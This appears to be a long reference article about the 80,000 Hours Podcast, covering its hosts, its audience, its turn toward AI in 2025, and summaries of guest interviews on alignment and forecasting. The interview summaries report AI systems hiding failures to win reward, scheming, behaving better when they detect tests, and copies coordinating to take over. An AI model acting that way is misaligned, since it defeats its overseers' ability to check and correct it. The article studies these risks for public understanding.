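# The 80,000 Hours Podcast with Rob Wiblin and Luisa Rodriguez, 2021 to 2025

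## Who made the show, and how much of it was about AI?

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a long-form interview show about large global problems and how people can use their careers to address them. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, is a nonprofit registered in England that advises people on careers that do good. It is named for the rough number of hours in a career. The organisation grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It also runs a website, a job board, a video programme and one-to-one advice calls. In 2024 it had the equivalent of about 37 full-time workers and costs of about $10.4 million, according to its review of 2023 to mid-2025.

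The first episode came out in June 2017, according to the entry *80,000 Hours Podcast* on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. By 2021 the show had settled into its format, usually a long conversation between one host and one guest. Over the whole run, most episodes last between 1 hour 36 minutes and 2 hours 51 minutes, according to figures from the directory PlayPodcasts, and a few come close to four hours. 80,000 Hours publishes a full transcript of every episode on its site, with links to further reading. The subjects varied widely, and in October and November 2021 alone they included handing out masks to millions of people, using gossip to get children vaccinated in India, the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics, and using paper mills and seaweed to feed everyone after a catastrophe.

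### The hosts and the producer

Rob Wiblin has hosted the show from the start. He studied genetics and economics in Australia, worked as a government economist, and joined 80,000 Hours in 2015 as head of research. He moved to the podcast full time at the start of 2021, according to his colleague Arden Koehler in a discussion of 80,000 Hours' review of 2021 and 2022. Besides interviewing, he managed the podcast team, set its strategy and later led the search for the organisation's new board. Michelle Hutchinson took over the management side in 2025.

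Keiran Harris produced the show, and 80,000 Hours' archive lists 204 podcast episodes under his name. In February 2022 he and Wiblin launched a second feed, 80k After Hours, with a behind-the-scenes episode. Harris probably left between November 2024 and March 2025. The last episode with his credit is #210, from November 2024. An earlier version of the feed's description named Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, and credited Harris as producer, but by mid-March 2025 it named only Wiblin and Rodriguez.

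Luisa Rodriguez first appeared on the show as a guest in November 2021 (#116), when she explained why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill everyone, a subject she had researched at the Forethought Foundation. Before that she had studied nuclear war at Rethink Priorities, a research group, and estimated the cost-effectiveness of aid programmes for the charity evaluator GiveWell and others. The 80,000 Hours site carries blog posts under her name starting in January 2022. She hosted her first interview that June (#131), with Lewis Dartnell, on how humanity could recover faster after an apocalypse, a topic close to her own research. She began hosting regularly in February 2023 with #145, on the abolition of slavery, and 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* lists her on fourteen numbered episodes that year. The site describes her as the show's second host.

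### Counting the AI episodes

The table below counts only numbered episodes, by year of release. An episode is AI-focused if its title and summary indicate that artificial intelligence is its main subject. An episode released in two parts under one number counts once. The table excludes reruns, compilations, unnumbered emergency episodes and everything on 80k After Hours. The last two columns give 80,000 Hours' audience figures, except that the 2025 subscriber number comes from Hutchinson.

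| Year | Numbered episodes | AI-focused | Share | Listening and viewing hours | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30 | 4 | 13% | 195,902 | 41,190 |
| 2022 | 24 | 3 | 13% | 275,194 | 60,738 |
| 2023 | 33 | 15 | 45% | 306,205 | 78,445 |
| 2024 | 35 | 11 | 31% | 374,880 | 99,416 |
| 2025 | 21 | 17 | 81% | 560,000 (annualised, June) | about 127,000 (November) |

Four episodes in 2021 were about AI. Brian Christian discussed alignment (#92), the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, appeared in two episodes (#107 and #108), and Holden Karnofsky discussed the idea that this could be the most important century (#109). In 2022 only three episodes were about AI, with Nova DasSarma on information security, Max Tegmark on AI and news selection, and Richard Ngo on large language models.

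Some of these episodes could be classified differently. The count includes Olah's second episode, which is mostly about getting a job at an AI lab without a degree, but excludes Nina Schick on synthetic media (#96) and Ajeya Cotra on how big the future could be (#90). The 2023 total includes two episodes on whether machines could be conscious and one with the historian Ian Morris on whether deep history points to an intelligence explosion. The eleven for 2024 include Ezra Karger on forecasts of existential risk (#200) and Ken Goldberg on why household robots are still missing (#201); a stricter count would exclude both, leaving nine. The 2025 figure excludes Andreas Mogensen on what people might owe to beings that are not conscious (#232), though AI is a large part of why people ask that question. These choices don't change the broad picture. Rodriguez's own tally for 2024 was around 12 of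 38, based on a slightly different set of releases.

AI's share of episodes rose unevenly. Between May and September 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, ten of the thirteen episodes from #150 to #162 were about AI. The three exceptions were Joe Carlsmith on philosophical confusion, Elie Hassenfeld on the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Hannah Ritchie on the environment. The share then fell, and in 2024 most of the show was again about other subjects, such as fish, insects, vaccines, ageing, pregnancy, and why babies are born small in Uttar Pradesh.

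Much of that swing coincides with changes in who did the interviews. Rodriguez is credited on 23 of the 35 numbered episodes of 2024, and only 5 of those 23 were about AI, compared with 6 of the other 12. In 2025 she is credited on just three numbered episodes, all about AI. An author credit on the site is a good but not certain sign of who asked the questions.

That helps to explain why AI's share of episodes jumped from 31% to 81% in 2025, even though the number of AI episodes rose by only six. The share rose mostly because the number of episodes on other subjects fell from 24 to 4. Apart from Mogensen's, those four were Ian Dunt on British government, Hugh White on American power, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie on defending against engineered pandemics.

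The full feed also covered a somewhat wider mix of topics than the numbered episodes suggest. In 2025, the podcast team released compilations on mental health, career advice and rebuilding after an apocalypse, as well as on AGI and information security. But other unnumbered releases were about AI, including emergency episodes on OpenAI's legal troubles and an interview with Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, which 80,000 Hours (2025) republished from another podcast.

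The site's own topic tags are a poor measure of how much of the show was about AI. The AI tag was on 49 episodes in May 2024, 74 of the 243 in 80,000 Hours' archive in September 2025, and 90 of the 277 there in July 2026. These are running totals since 2017, so they make any change within a few years look smaller, and one episode can carry many tags. Worse, the staff keep reorganising the tags. Between May 2024 and September 2025 the "World problems" category grew by 79 episodes, about twice as many as the show's numbered releases in that time, so someone must have relabelled old ones. "Reasoning well" went from 44 episodes to 1 in the following ten months.

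### The decision of March 2025

On 20 March 2025 the chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced that the organisation would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) presented this as less of a break than it looked, because 80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. It was a real break for the podcast, which had been covering a wide range of subjects, while the advice team had already been favouring people interested in AI.

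Bowerman gave three reasons. It had become plausible that AGI would arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have guessed five years earlier. There was still time to influence it before laws and norms were set. And 80,000 Hours could bring more people into the work. 80,000 Hours would judge new material by how much it helped AI go better, rather than by whether it was about AI, so an episode on pandemics could still qualify.

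The weak spot was the evidence for 2030. One piece was the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, which had moved from the late 2050s to 2030 in about three years. A commenter named David pointed out under 80,000 Hours' announcement that an AI could meet the forecast's criteria by passing some coding and knowledge benchmarks, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person in conversation. It would not have to work for days on end or learn a new job at human speed. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it mainly to show how far opinion had shifted. The other evidence was an analysis by the research group Epoch of the limits to scaling AI, the views of people inside AI companies, and a survey of arguments for and against expecting AGI soon.

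The version of 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on the organisation's own website now refers to AGI "within the next decade", but the two versions agreed in 2025. According to a footnote, the page said "AGI by 2030" through January 2026. The staff then changed it because they had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though they gave each period less than a 50% chance. The date that had opened the case for urgency therefore slipped within a year, but a serious chance of AGI by 2035 would still be a reason to change what a careers charity does.

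Many of the objectors accepted that AI mattered. A commenter called Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to put its AI work under a new name and keep the broad careers service, because nobody could quickly rebuild thirteen years of trust and search ranking. A staff member replied under 80,000 Hours' post that they had considered a separate site and might still build one, but that the hard question was what to do with the people and the website they already had. Another commenter asked what would happen to the organisation's reputation if AI progress levelled off. Koehler answered that it might well suffer, but that a plateau would be better for the world, though worse for 80,000 Hours.

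One commenter argued against dropping podcast episodes on neglected problems other than AI. The commenter said such episodes can bring a problem interest, talent and donations, as Meghan Barrett's interview on insects seemed to have done. Most of the people who responded would not otherwise have put the same effort into AI, the commenter reasoned, so dropping the episodes would hurt other causes a lot and help AI little. The commenter suggested letting outside groups make episodes for the feed, with 80,000 Hours keeping a veto.

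Rodriguez replied that the team tentatively expected about 80% of releases over the next two years to be on AI. She wrote that her tally for 2024 did not match the urgency the staff felt. She had loved making episodes on invertebrates, global health and wild animals, and was very sad there would be fewer, but she endorsed the change. Her reply doesn't really answer the point about who would otherwise have worked on what. It relies on the show's limited capacity, since each interview on insects takes the place of one on AI, whatever its listeners go on to do. Of the 19 numbered episodes after the announcement, 15 were on AI, almost exactly the share she expected.

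### The audience, and what the show did to it

Listening time roughly doubled between 2020 and 2022 and kept growing, with most of the later growth coming from video. It reached 374,880 hours in 2024, up 22% from the year before. That rise came from video, while Spotify, Apple and the other audio platforms stayed mostly flat. The team moved to a video-first approach in late 2024, and YouTube's share of engagement time rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025. 80,000 Hours warned in the same review that YouTube viewers may be less engaged than the old audience, so an hour in 2025 may be less valuable to the organisation than an hour in 2021.

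These figures don't show whether the turn to AI attracted people or drove them away, because the show switched to video within months of changing subject. Audience hours grew by 11% in 2023, when AI took up nearly half the show, and by twice that in 2024, when it took up less than a third. Video may again have affected the growth.

The show's effect on what people do is even harder to measure, and the best numbers come from surveys. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of this kind of work, asked people what had drawn them to work on global catastrophic risks. *Changes to the 80k podcast* (Hutchinson, 2025) reports that 45% of those who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them cited the podcast, more than cited any of its other programmes. Respondents could name several programmes. In the 2024 EA Survey, a poll of people in effective altruism, the podcast did about as well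 as the movement's main conferences when people said what had most helped them have an impact.

That is decent evidence that the show mattered to people who ended up in the field, but it leaves out everyone who listened and did nothing, or who soon stopped listening. Brenton Mayer, who ran impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours until late 2022, acknowledged such problems in the discussion of the 2021–22 review, and said he had never found one measure he would rely on. The closest needed hundreds of hours of work and many judgement calls, on which raters often disagreed. It also relied on interviews by the organisation's own staff, and people may be inclined to say kind things to them. Both surveys also came before March 2025, so respondents were rating the earlier, varied show, but Hutchinson used the results to argue for expanding a podcast that was by then four-fifths about AI.

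### What listeners complained about

Hutchinson's post of 10 November 2025 was partly a job advertisement. The team wanted more hosts and episodes, and 80,000 Hours had already been recruiting to turn the podcast into a "more comprehensive media platform" on AGI. She expected around 80% of episodes to be on AI "for the foreseeable future", and the replies were mostly about that.

Matt Lerner wrote that he listened much less than before, partly because he thought about AI enough at work, and that he also shared episodes much less with people outside effective altruism. Someone who would happily have listened to three hours on vaccines might have subscribed and learned about AI later. Forum users gave his comment 108 points of approval and the post itself 79. Another listener had recommended the show to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since the change. Ozzie Gooen found much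 non-technical talk about AI "highly repetitive", and an AI professional with an interest in safety said the same of the show. A Canadian listener complained that the guests on AI were mostly white men from rich countries, too narrow a group to give a proper picture of the risks.

In her objection, Yarrow Bouchard asked for guests who doubt that today's language models will lead to AGI, and named François Chollet, Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins. She argued that even a host who was 95% sure such guests were wrong would learn to make a better case by having to answer them. She praised the June 2025 interview with Toby Ord, who had questioned the returns from ever larger models, as an example. Hutchinson thanked her for the suggestions. None of the four was on the show's guest list in July 2026.

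Hutchinson conceded more to the complaint that the show was repetitive, and asked for suggestions of neglected topics. She said episodes like Hugh White's would stay common, but there would be fewer on global development. Wiblin said he had himself started to worry that the show had become too narrow. But he also argued that a podcast can justifiably be duller if it aims to equip people who already work on AI or are about to. He gave the AI Policy Podcast as an example of a show that was less fun than his used to be but very influential. Repetition can also be worthwhile on YouTube, where the algorithm can show a well-made explanation of familiar points to new viewers, even if regular subscribers find it tedious.

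Lerner had a good answer available in the audience data, since most of the new hours were coming from people whom 80,000 Hours itself suspected of being less engaged. Wiblin didn't press the point very far. He concluded that the show had "swung too far away from what people like" and needed more unexpected guests and a wider range of topics. It is unclear how much the range has widened since. By June 2026 the show had a third host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, who had come to 80,000 Hours after a year of research on when AGI might arrive, and 80,000 Hours was advertising the show as "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else".

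## What did guests say about how AI works, what could go wrong, and how soon?

### Looking inside neural networks

In August 2021 Wiblin interviewed Chris Olah (#107), who had led a research team at OpenAI and then left to help found Anthropic, another AI company. Olah works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work. A neural network consists of many simple computing units, called neurons, joined by connections of different strengths. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights, until the network performs well. Nobody sets them by hand, so a company can end up with a program that recognises dogs without knowing how the program does it. Olah worried most about problems nobody had thought of, which tests can miss because they cover only the situations somebody chose to test.

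In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said his method was to work out what each neuron responds to and then how the neurons connect. A feature is usually a single neuron that responds to one kind of thing, such as a curve or a change of colour. A circuit is a group of features, plus the weights between them, that builds later features out of earlier ones.

Olah's example was how an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads. Simple detectors feed more complex ones. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah and his colleagues that Wiblin used to prepare for the interview, describes how the network puts together a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. It has two paths, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each stage, neurons on each path suppress those on the other, because a head can't face both ways. The two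 paths then join in a detector that fires for a dog's head facing either way.

As a strict test of whether he had understood a circuit, Olah could set its weights to zero, write new ones by hand, put the circuit back into the network and see whether it still did the same job. But the largest circuit anyone had understood this carefully had about 50,000 parameters (roughly, weights), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Olah was still optimistic, because the same patterns recur within and between networks, and because people might put a lot of labour into the problem if the stakes were high enough.

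The best argument for looking inside models was how often Olah had been surprised by what he found. About 5% of the last layer of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, dealt with geography, which he said he would never have guessed. CLIP also had neurons for almost every trait that American discrimination law protects, including pregnancy and disability. Someone who checked only for bias by race and sex would have missed most of them.

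If full understanding proved impossible, Olah hoped researchers could at least understand the parts that matter most, or catch some problems some of the time. The field has ended up closer to that fallback. In 2025 Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours (#222) that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple tools for detecting a chosen concept in a network's internal activity. He wanted to use them alongside several other safety methods.

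### Holden Karnofsky's three interviews

Holden Karnofsky gave three interviews about AI between 2021 and 2025, and by the third he was working for a company building it. In August 2021 (#109), he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation he co-founded, and had just written a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. 80,000 Hours summed up part of his case as the claim that a boring future is an illusion, and that people expect one only because they haven't looked closely at the idea.

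In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky argued that economic growth at the present rate must be a brief episode. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would become more than 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer atoms than that, so each atom would have to support more than one economy as big as today's. He compared living through this period to being on a "rocket ship that took off five seconds ago". This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that the present is normal, but it doesn't single out this century over one a thousand years from now. For that, he relied on forecasts of AI and on the idea that AI or digital copies of human minds could do research in enormous numbers.

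By July 2023 (#158) Karnofsky had turned from the broad picture to the specific danger that AIs might take over even if they were no smarter than people. Training a large model takes far more compute (processing power) than running one copy of it. He had estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. If those copies shared aims that people did not, they could earn money, break into computer systems and recruit human helpers, as a hostile country of that size might. The argument depends on the copies working together before anyone notices.

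His four-part playbook was alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, at least one successful and careful AI company, and information security good enough to stop thieves from copying the models. Wiblin and Rodriguez's *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (2025) includes a clip of him arguing that misaligned AI probably won't kill everyone, and that AI could be dangerous even if it did what its owners wanted.

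Karnofsky changed his mind most about how much people could do. He had ended his 2021 essays with a call to vigilance, because he could think of few actions that would clearly help. In October 2025, in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (#226), he said that safety work had once suited mainly theorists and people who could invent their own projects, but that there were now plenty of well-defined projects and a use for almost any skill. He also denied that the race to build AGI was a coordination failure, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to go first.

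Karnofsky worked at Anthropic by then, so his view of the company is an insider's, and he spent part of the interview making the case for working there. Wiblin asked him whether Anthropic was doing enough and whether anyone could trust it or any other AI company. Karnofsky had a connection to Anthropic before he took the job, because he is married to Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders. He also had an earlier link with OpenAI through a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which he discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. Taking the job at Anthropic was consistent with his 2023 playbook, which already included a careful AI company.

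### Can training teach an AI to deceive?

Ajeya Cotra, whom Wiblin interviewed in March 2023 (#151), also worked at Open Philanthropy, which Wiblin told listeners was 80,000 Hours' largest donor. She was worried because she expected AI to understand people very well. She did not expect it to misunderstand them, like a kitchen robot that cooks the family cat because there is no ham.

She asked listeners to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. He has to hire someone to run it, using interviews and work trials he designs himself. She described three kinds of applicant who would look equally good to him: Saints, who want to help him; Sycophants, who want his approval and will mislead him to get it; and Schemers, who have their own plans and behave well until they control the money.

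Wiblin objected that honesty is simpler than deceit, so training should produce Saints. Cotra replied that people who train an AI on results they can't fully check will sometimes reward it for concealing a failure. In her analogy, if the company has a bad quarter, the Saint says so, while the Sycophant and the Schemer hide the loss. The child can't check the accounts, so he concludes that those two are better managers and prefers them.

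Catching and punishing an AI's deception may not make it honest. In Cotra's example, an AI writes code that passes the programmers' tests only because it has copied the answers, and it also falsifies some financial records. The programmers notice the bad code and penalise it, but they miss the records. The AI then writes honest code, and the programmers can't tell whether it has become more honest in general or has learned which tricks people catch. Wiblin found it perverse that punishing deception might produce better deception. Cotra answered that the punishment would work perfectly well on the behaviour people could see, but that its effect on the AI's motives was an open question.

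She thought an AI that knew it was in training would make this worse, because it could behave well whenever it recognised a test. One remedy was to have the AI propose plans and to reward it for those that people could understand, while rewarding another AI for finding flaws in them. The drawback is that people would have to reject good ideas they couldn't understand, like some of the moves that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against human champions.

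Cotra's colleagues disagreed about how much error training could tolerate. Some feared that rewarding a lie once in 10,000 times would be enough to favour the liars. Others compared the model to a child who sometimes gets away with stealing sweets but still grows up honest. Cotra wanted experiments that varied the error rate. She also said her own analogy was flawed, because the heir chooses between fully formed adults, while training changes one model a little at a time. People might therefore be able to steer the model towards honesty before it is clever enough to fool them.

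Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, emphasised that possibility in an interview recorded the same month (#154). He wasn't answering Cotra directly, and he accepted a good deal of her case. Training changes a network only through the corrections it receives, so if two different goals would have led to the same corrections, you can't tell from good behaviour which one the network has learned. But in Wiblin and Harris's *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (2023), he objected that people often go on to imagine a hostile superintelligence, work out how it would defeat a safety method, and conclude that the method is useless. Most such methods are meant to be used from the start of training, when the network is a set of random numbers and has no plans to defeat them.

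Shah thought that nobody had good grounds for confidence in either direction, and any probability between 1% and 50% that misaligned AI would lead to disaster seemed defensible to him. He offered a few mild reasons for hope, including that intelligent creatures don't always pursue power or even their own obvious interests. He recalled some medical students who refused to guess on a multiple-choice exam even after a classmate showed them that guessing would raise their expected score. He didn't think this should change anyone's view much, and it shouldn't, because companies are trying hard to make AI better at pursuing goals than those students were.

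Later evidence has favoured Cotra's view of the mechanism but hasn't settled how dangerous it is. In 2025 Marius Hobbhahn described an attempt to train models not to scheme against their users (#229). His team reduced the scheming a lot but couldn't eliminate it, according to 80,000 Hours. The models had also become better at recognising tests and schemed less when they thought they were being tested, which may explain some of the improvement.

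When Cotra came back about two and a half years after her 2023 interview, Wiblin read out a list of problems she had raised early, including sycophancy, awareness of tests and misbehaviour that becomes hidden. The list was fair but included only what she had got right, and it left out her guess that perhaps no more than a couple of steps separated GPT-4 from systems that could take over. Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also returned, in an interview recorded in December 2025. He told Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely, and that people would probably see the problems coming.

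### How fast could it happen?

Whether people would have time to react to such problems depends partly on how long takeoff lasts. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human intellectual work to doing all of it. Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, explained his model of it to Rodriguez in May 2023 (#150). He measured takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of that work, weighted by economic value, to when it could readily do 100%.

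He worked mainly with effective compute, which is spending on training multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. He guessed how much of it AI would need at the start and end of the takeoff, and his central guess was that the end would take about 10,000 times as much. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, the takeoff would last four years.

Davidson expected growth to accelerate. AI that does 20% of intellectual work can help to design chips and improve algorithms, and its profits attract more investment. Effective compute then grows faster, AI takes over more of the research, and growth speeds up again. He put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than three years at about 50%, and less than one year at about 25%. The weak point is the 10,000 figure, which nobody has measured. If it were a hundred times bigger or smaller, the answer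 would change a great deal. 80,000 Hours later paired his argument for explosive growth with a clip of the economist Michael Webb explaining why he didn't believe it.

In the later interview, Cotra said people had focused too much on AI improving its own software. Drawing on newer work by Davidson, she said AIs would also have to run the chip factories, and the mines and machine makers that supply them, before they could make more of themselves without human help. She thought this might take only a year or two once AI could outperform every human expert at work done on a computer.

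By 2025, forecasts could draw on measurements of AI progress. That June, Wiblin interviewed Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do unaided (#217). METR pays skilled people to do software and reasoning tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and finds how long a task takes people when a model succeeds at it half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, the figure was about an hour. The figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months since 2024.

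A one-hour task here is one that takes a person an hour, however long the AI needs. A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and METR's tasks are tidier than real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR found how much that can matter in a 2025 trial, where experienced programmers took longer to finish their tasks with AI tools than without them. Cotra was glad that METR had run the trial, but she didn't expect the result to last.

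Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, questioned a different set of graphs (#219). AI companies like to show a model's error falling in a straight line as compute increases, but the scales on these charts are logarithmic, so each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute required. In the best-known version, error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, so halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Ord made a similar point about models that reason at length before they answer, where each equal gain in score also took several times as much compute as the last.

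The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't measure how useful the next improvement will be. A small fall in error at predicting text has sometimes been the difference between a model that writes nonsense and one that can write a working program. Ord knew this. He was arguing that progress would soon become unaffordable if it depended on compute alone, so anyone forecasting rapid progress needs to say where else it will come from.

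### Why debate hardly changed anyone's mind

In September 2024 (#200), Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, discussed evidence on whether debate could bring people's estimates closer. Between June and October 2022, the institute brought together 80 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events over a year or two. They made their forecasts alone and then debated them in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

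The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates barely moved closer together.

The institute then tried a smaller group of eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical. After two months of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two sides didn't disagree much about the next few years, so few events in that time could prove either wrong. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and extraordinary claims need strong evidence. The worried group thought creating something cleverer than people was itself a good reason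 to expect trouble.

Cotra saw the same deadlock in arguments about economic growth, where thoughtful people expect AI to add anything from 0.3 percentage points a year to more than 1,000%. She thought each side has a theory of why the other is mistaken. Sceptics remember that people made similar predictions about television and computers. Believers think sceptics always assume bottlenecks without checking how much each one would slow things down. Each side therefore sees a new argument from the other as another example of the same error.

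### How the forecasts have fared

None of the main forecast dates has arrived yet, but the forecasts have moved earlier. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of around 2050 for transformative AI, and she moved it to about 2040 in 2022. Wiblin made the report sound bolder than it was when he said in 2023 that she had earlier given a 50% chance by 2036. By the time she returned to the show, she expected AI that could beat every human expert at computer-based work to arrive in the early 2030s. The definitions differ somewhat, but most of the change is real, and because she kept moving in the same direction, her earlier estimates were probably too cautious. Karnofsky's 2021 estimate, a little over 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, now looks cautious as well.

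In 2023 Cotra said that a lot depended on whether models that could write a good page of code could also manage a project that would take a person three days. If they could, transformative AI might be only a few years away, and if not, it might take more than fifteen. By December 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is roughly in line with METR's graph. Starting from one hour in February 2025, task length would reach about nine hours by December 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and about 45 hours if it doubled every four.

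In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' larger error is a reason to trust them less about the speed of AI progress, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction.

In a solo episode in early 2026, Wiblin said that many people in AI had moved their AGI forecasts earlier after the first reasoning models came out, then later in the second half of 2025. 80,000 Hours made a similar correction when it stopped referring to AGI by 2030. AGI had not arrived by December 2026, but it could still arrive by 2030.

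People may still disagree in 2030 about who was right. Cotra recalled a panel in New York at which about seven of the ten speakers predicted that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can. Eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she asked some of them how both could be true, they replied that in a sense AGI was already here.

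## What did the show say about AI companies, regulation and security?

### OpenAI's plan to align superintelligence

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the work. Two weeks later Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, explained the plan to 80,000 Hours (#159).

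At the time, AI companies aligned chatbots mainly by asking people to compare answers and rewarding the model for the ones they preferred. Like Cotra, Leike expected trouble once models did work that people couldn't properly check. He proposed using AI to help check it. For example, confirming that a reported bug is real is much easier than finding every bug in a program, so people can supervise an AI that reports bugs, then use it to supervise the AI that writes the code.

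The team wanted to align an AI about as capable as the best human alignment researchers, rather than a superintelligence, and then run it on a huge scale to do the rest of the research. Leike hoped to tell an AI that really wanted to help from one of Cotra's Schemers by looking inside the models and running tests that weren't used in their training.

A sceptical listener asked whether 20% of the compute secured by 2023 would look small beside what OpenAI bought later. Leike answered that the commitment should be compared with earlier spending on alignment, which it would much more than triple. He was also fairly confident that OpenAI would give him more compute if he had a good plan for it.

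Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team, which had lasted ten months. Leike wrote that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised 20%. Nobody could make OpenAI keep its promise, which was a bigger problem than the listener's worry that the promise was too small.

After the team ended, Leike kept working at Anthropic on using AI to do alignment research. There is still no good evidence that this approach works. In an episode recorded in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thought the companies' alignment plans might work. But according to Tom Reed's summary, he saw no compelling evidence that they would still work once AI passed human level.

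### Anthropic's safety policy

About two weeks after Leike left OpenAI, Wiblin interviewed Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic who ran the main stage of training for its models (#197). Joseph defended Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, under which the company would add safeguards as its models became more dangerous. He said Anthropic had defined "red line" abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a weapon of mass destruction as easily as an expert could. It then designed easier tests to give warning well before a model reached a red line. One test compared people using Claude with people using a search engine.

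If a model passed those tests, Anthropic could show that the tests were poor and ask its board to approve better ones. Otherwise the company had to adopt the next set of precautions, AI Safety Level 3. These included security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model, and a trial in which experts tried hard to make it misbehave. If the company couldn't meet the standard, it had to stop training or hold back the release.

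Joseph liked the policy because people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on what to do if it appeared. It also made safety a condition of earning money. About once a week, someone from a safety team asked him when Level 3 would arrive, because the team's work was due when models reached a certain ability rather than on a set date.

Wiblin thought the policy was a good start but that outsiders would eventually have to run it. He said that words like "unlikely" and "substantial" left a lot of room for interpretation, and that Anthropic was assessing its own work, which nobody would accept from a company's accountants. Joseph agreed that he would be more comfortable with outside auditors, but said there was no established profession to do the job.

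Wiblin's Twitter followers worried most often that Anthropic could simply drop the policy. Joseph replied that the board would have to approve any change and that staff would refuse to ignore the rules. Wiblin pointed out that OpenAI's board had also looked powerful on paper. Joseph relied partly on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and would eventually choose most of the company's board. That answer looks weaker now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

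Wiblin's best objection was about computer security. Anthropic expected that its later safety levels would require it to protect models from the most capable states, which nobody knew how to do. He predicted the company would then have to choose between a very long pause and a weaker policy, and that the pressure to weaken it would be strong. Joseph said Anthropic should pause, put everything into safety and security, and make the case to governments. He expected the danger to be much clearer by then, so other people would listen.

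Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define each safety level before building models that reached the one below, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In May 2025 it decided that Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the threats Level 3 covered didn't depend much on insiders stealing the model. It applied Level 3 for the first time that same month.

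Anthropic made a big change to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Until then, it had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding measures into the second group. Anthropic (2026) explained that governments had been slow to act and that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. It cited a report from RAND, a research institute, which described the highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

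Wiblin had identified the problem almost two years early. He imagined Anthropic stuck for months with a model it couldn't safely use, though the company rewrote the policy before that happened. Joseph had hoped the danger would be obvious by then, but it wasn't. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were out before the studies ended.

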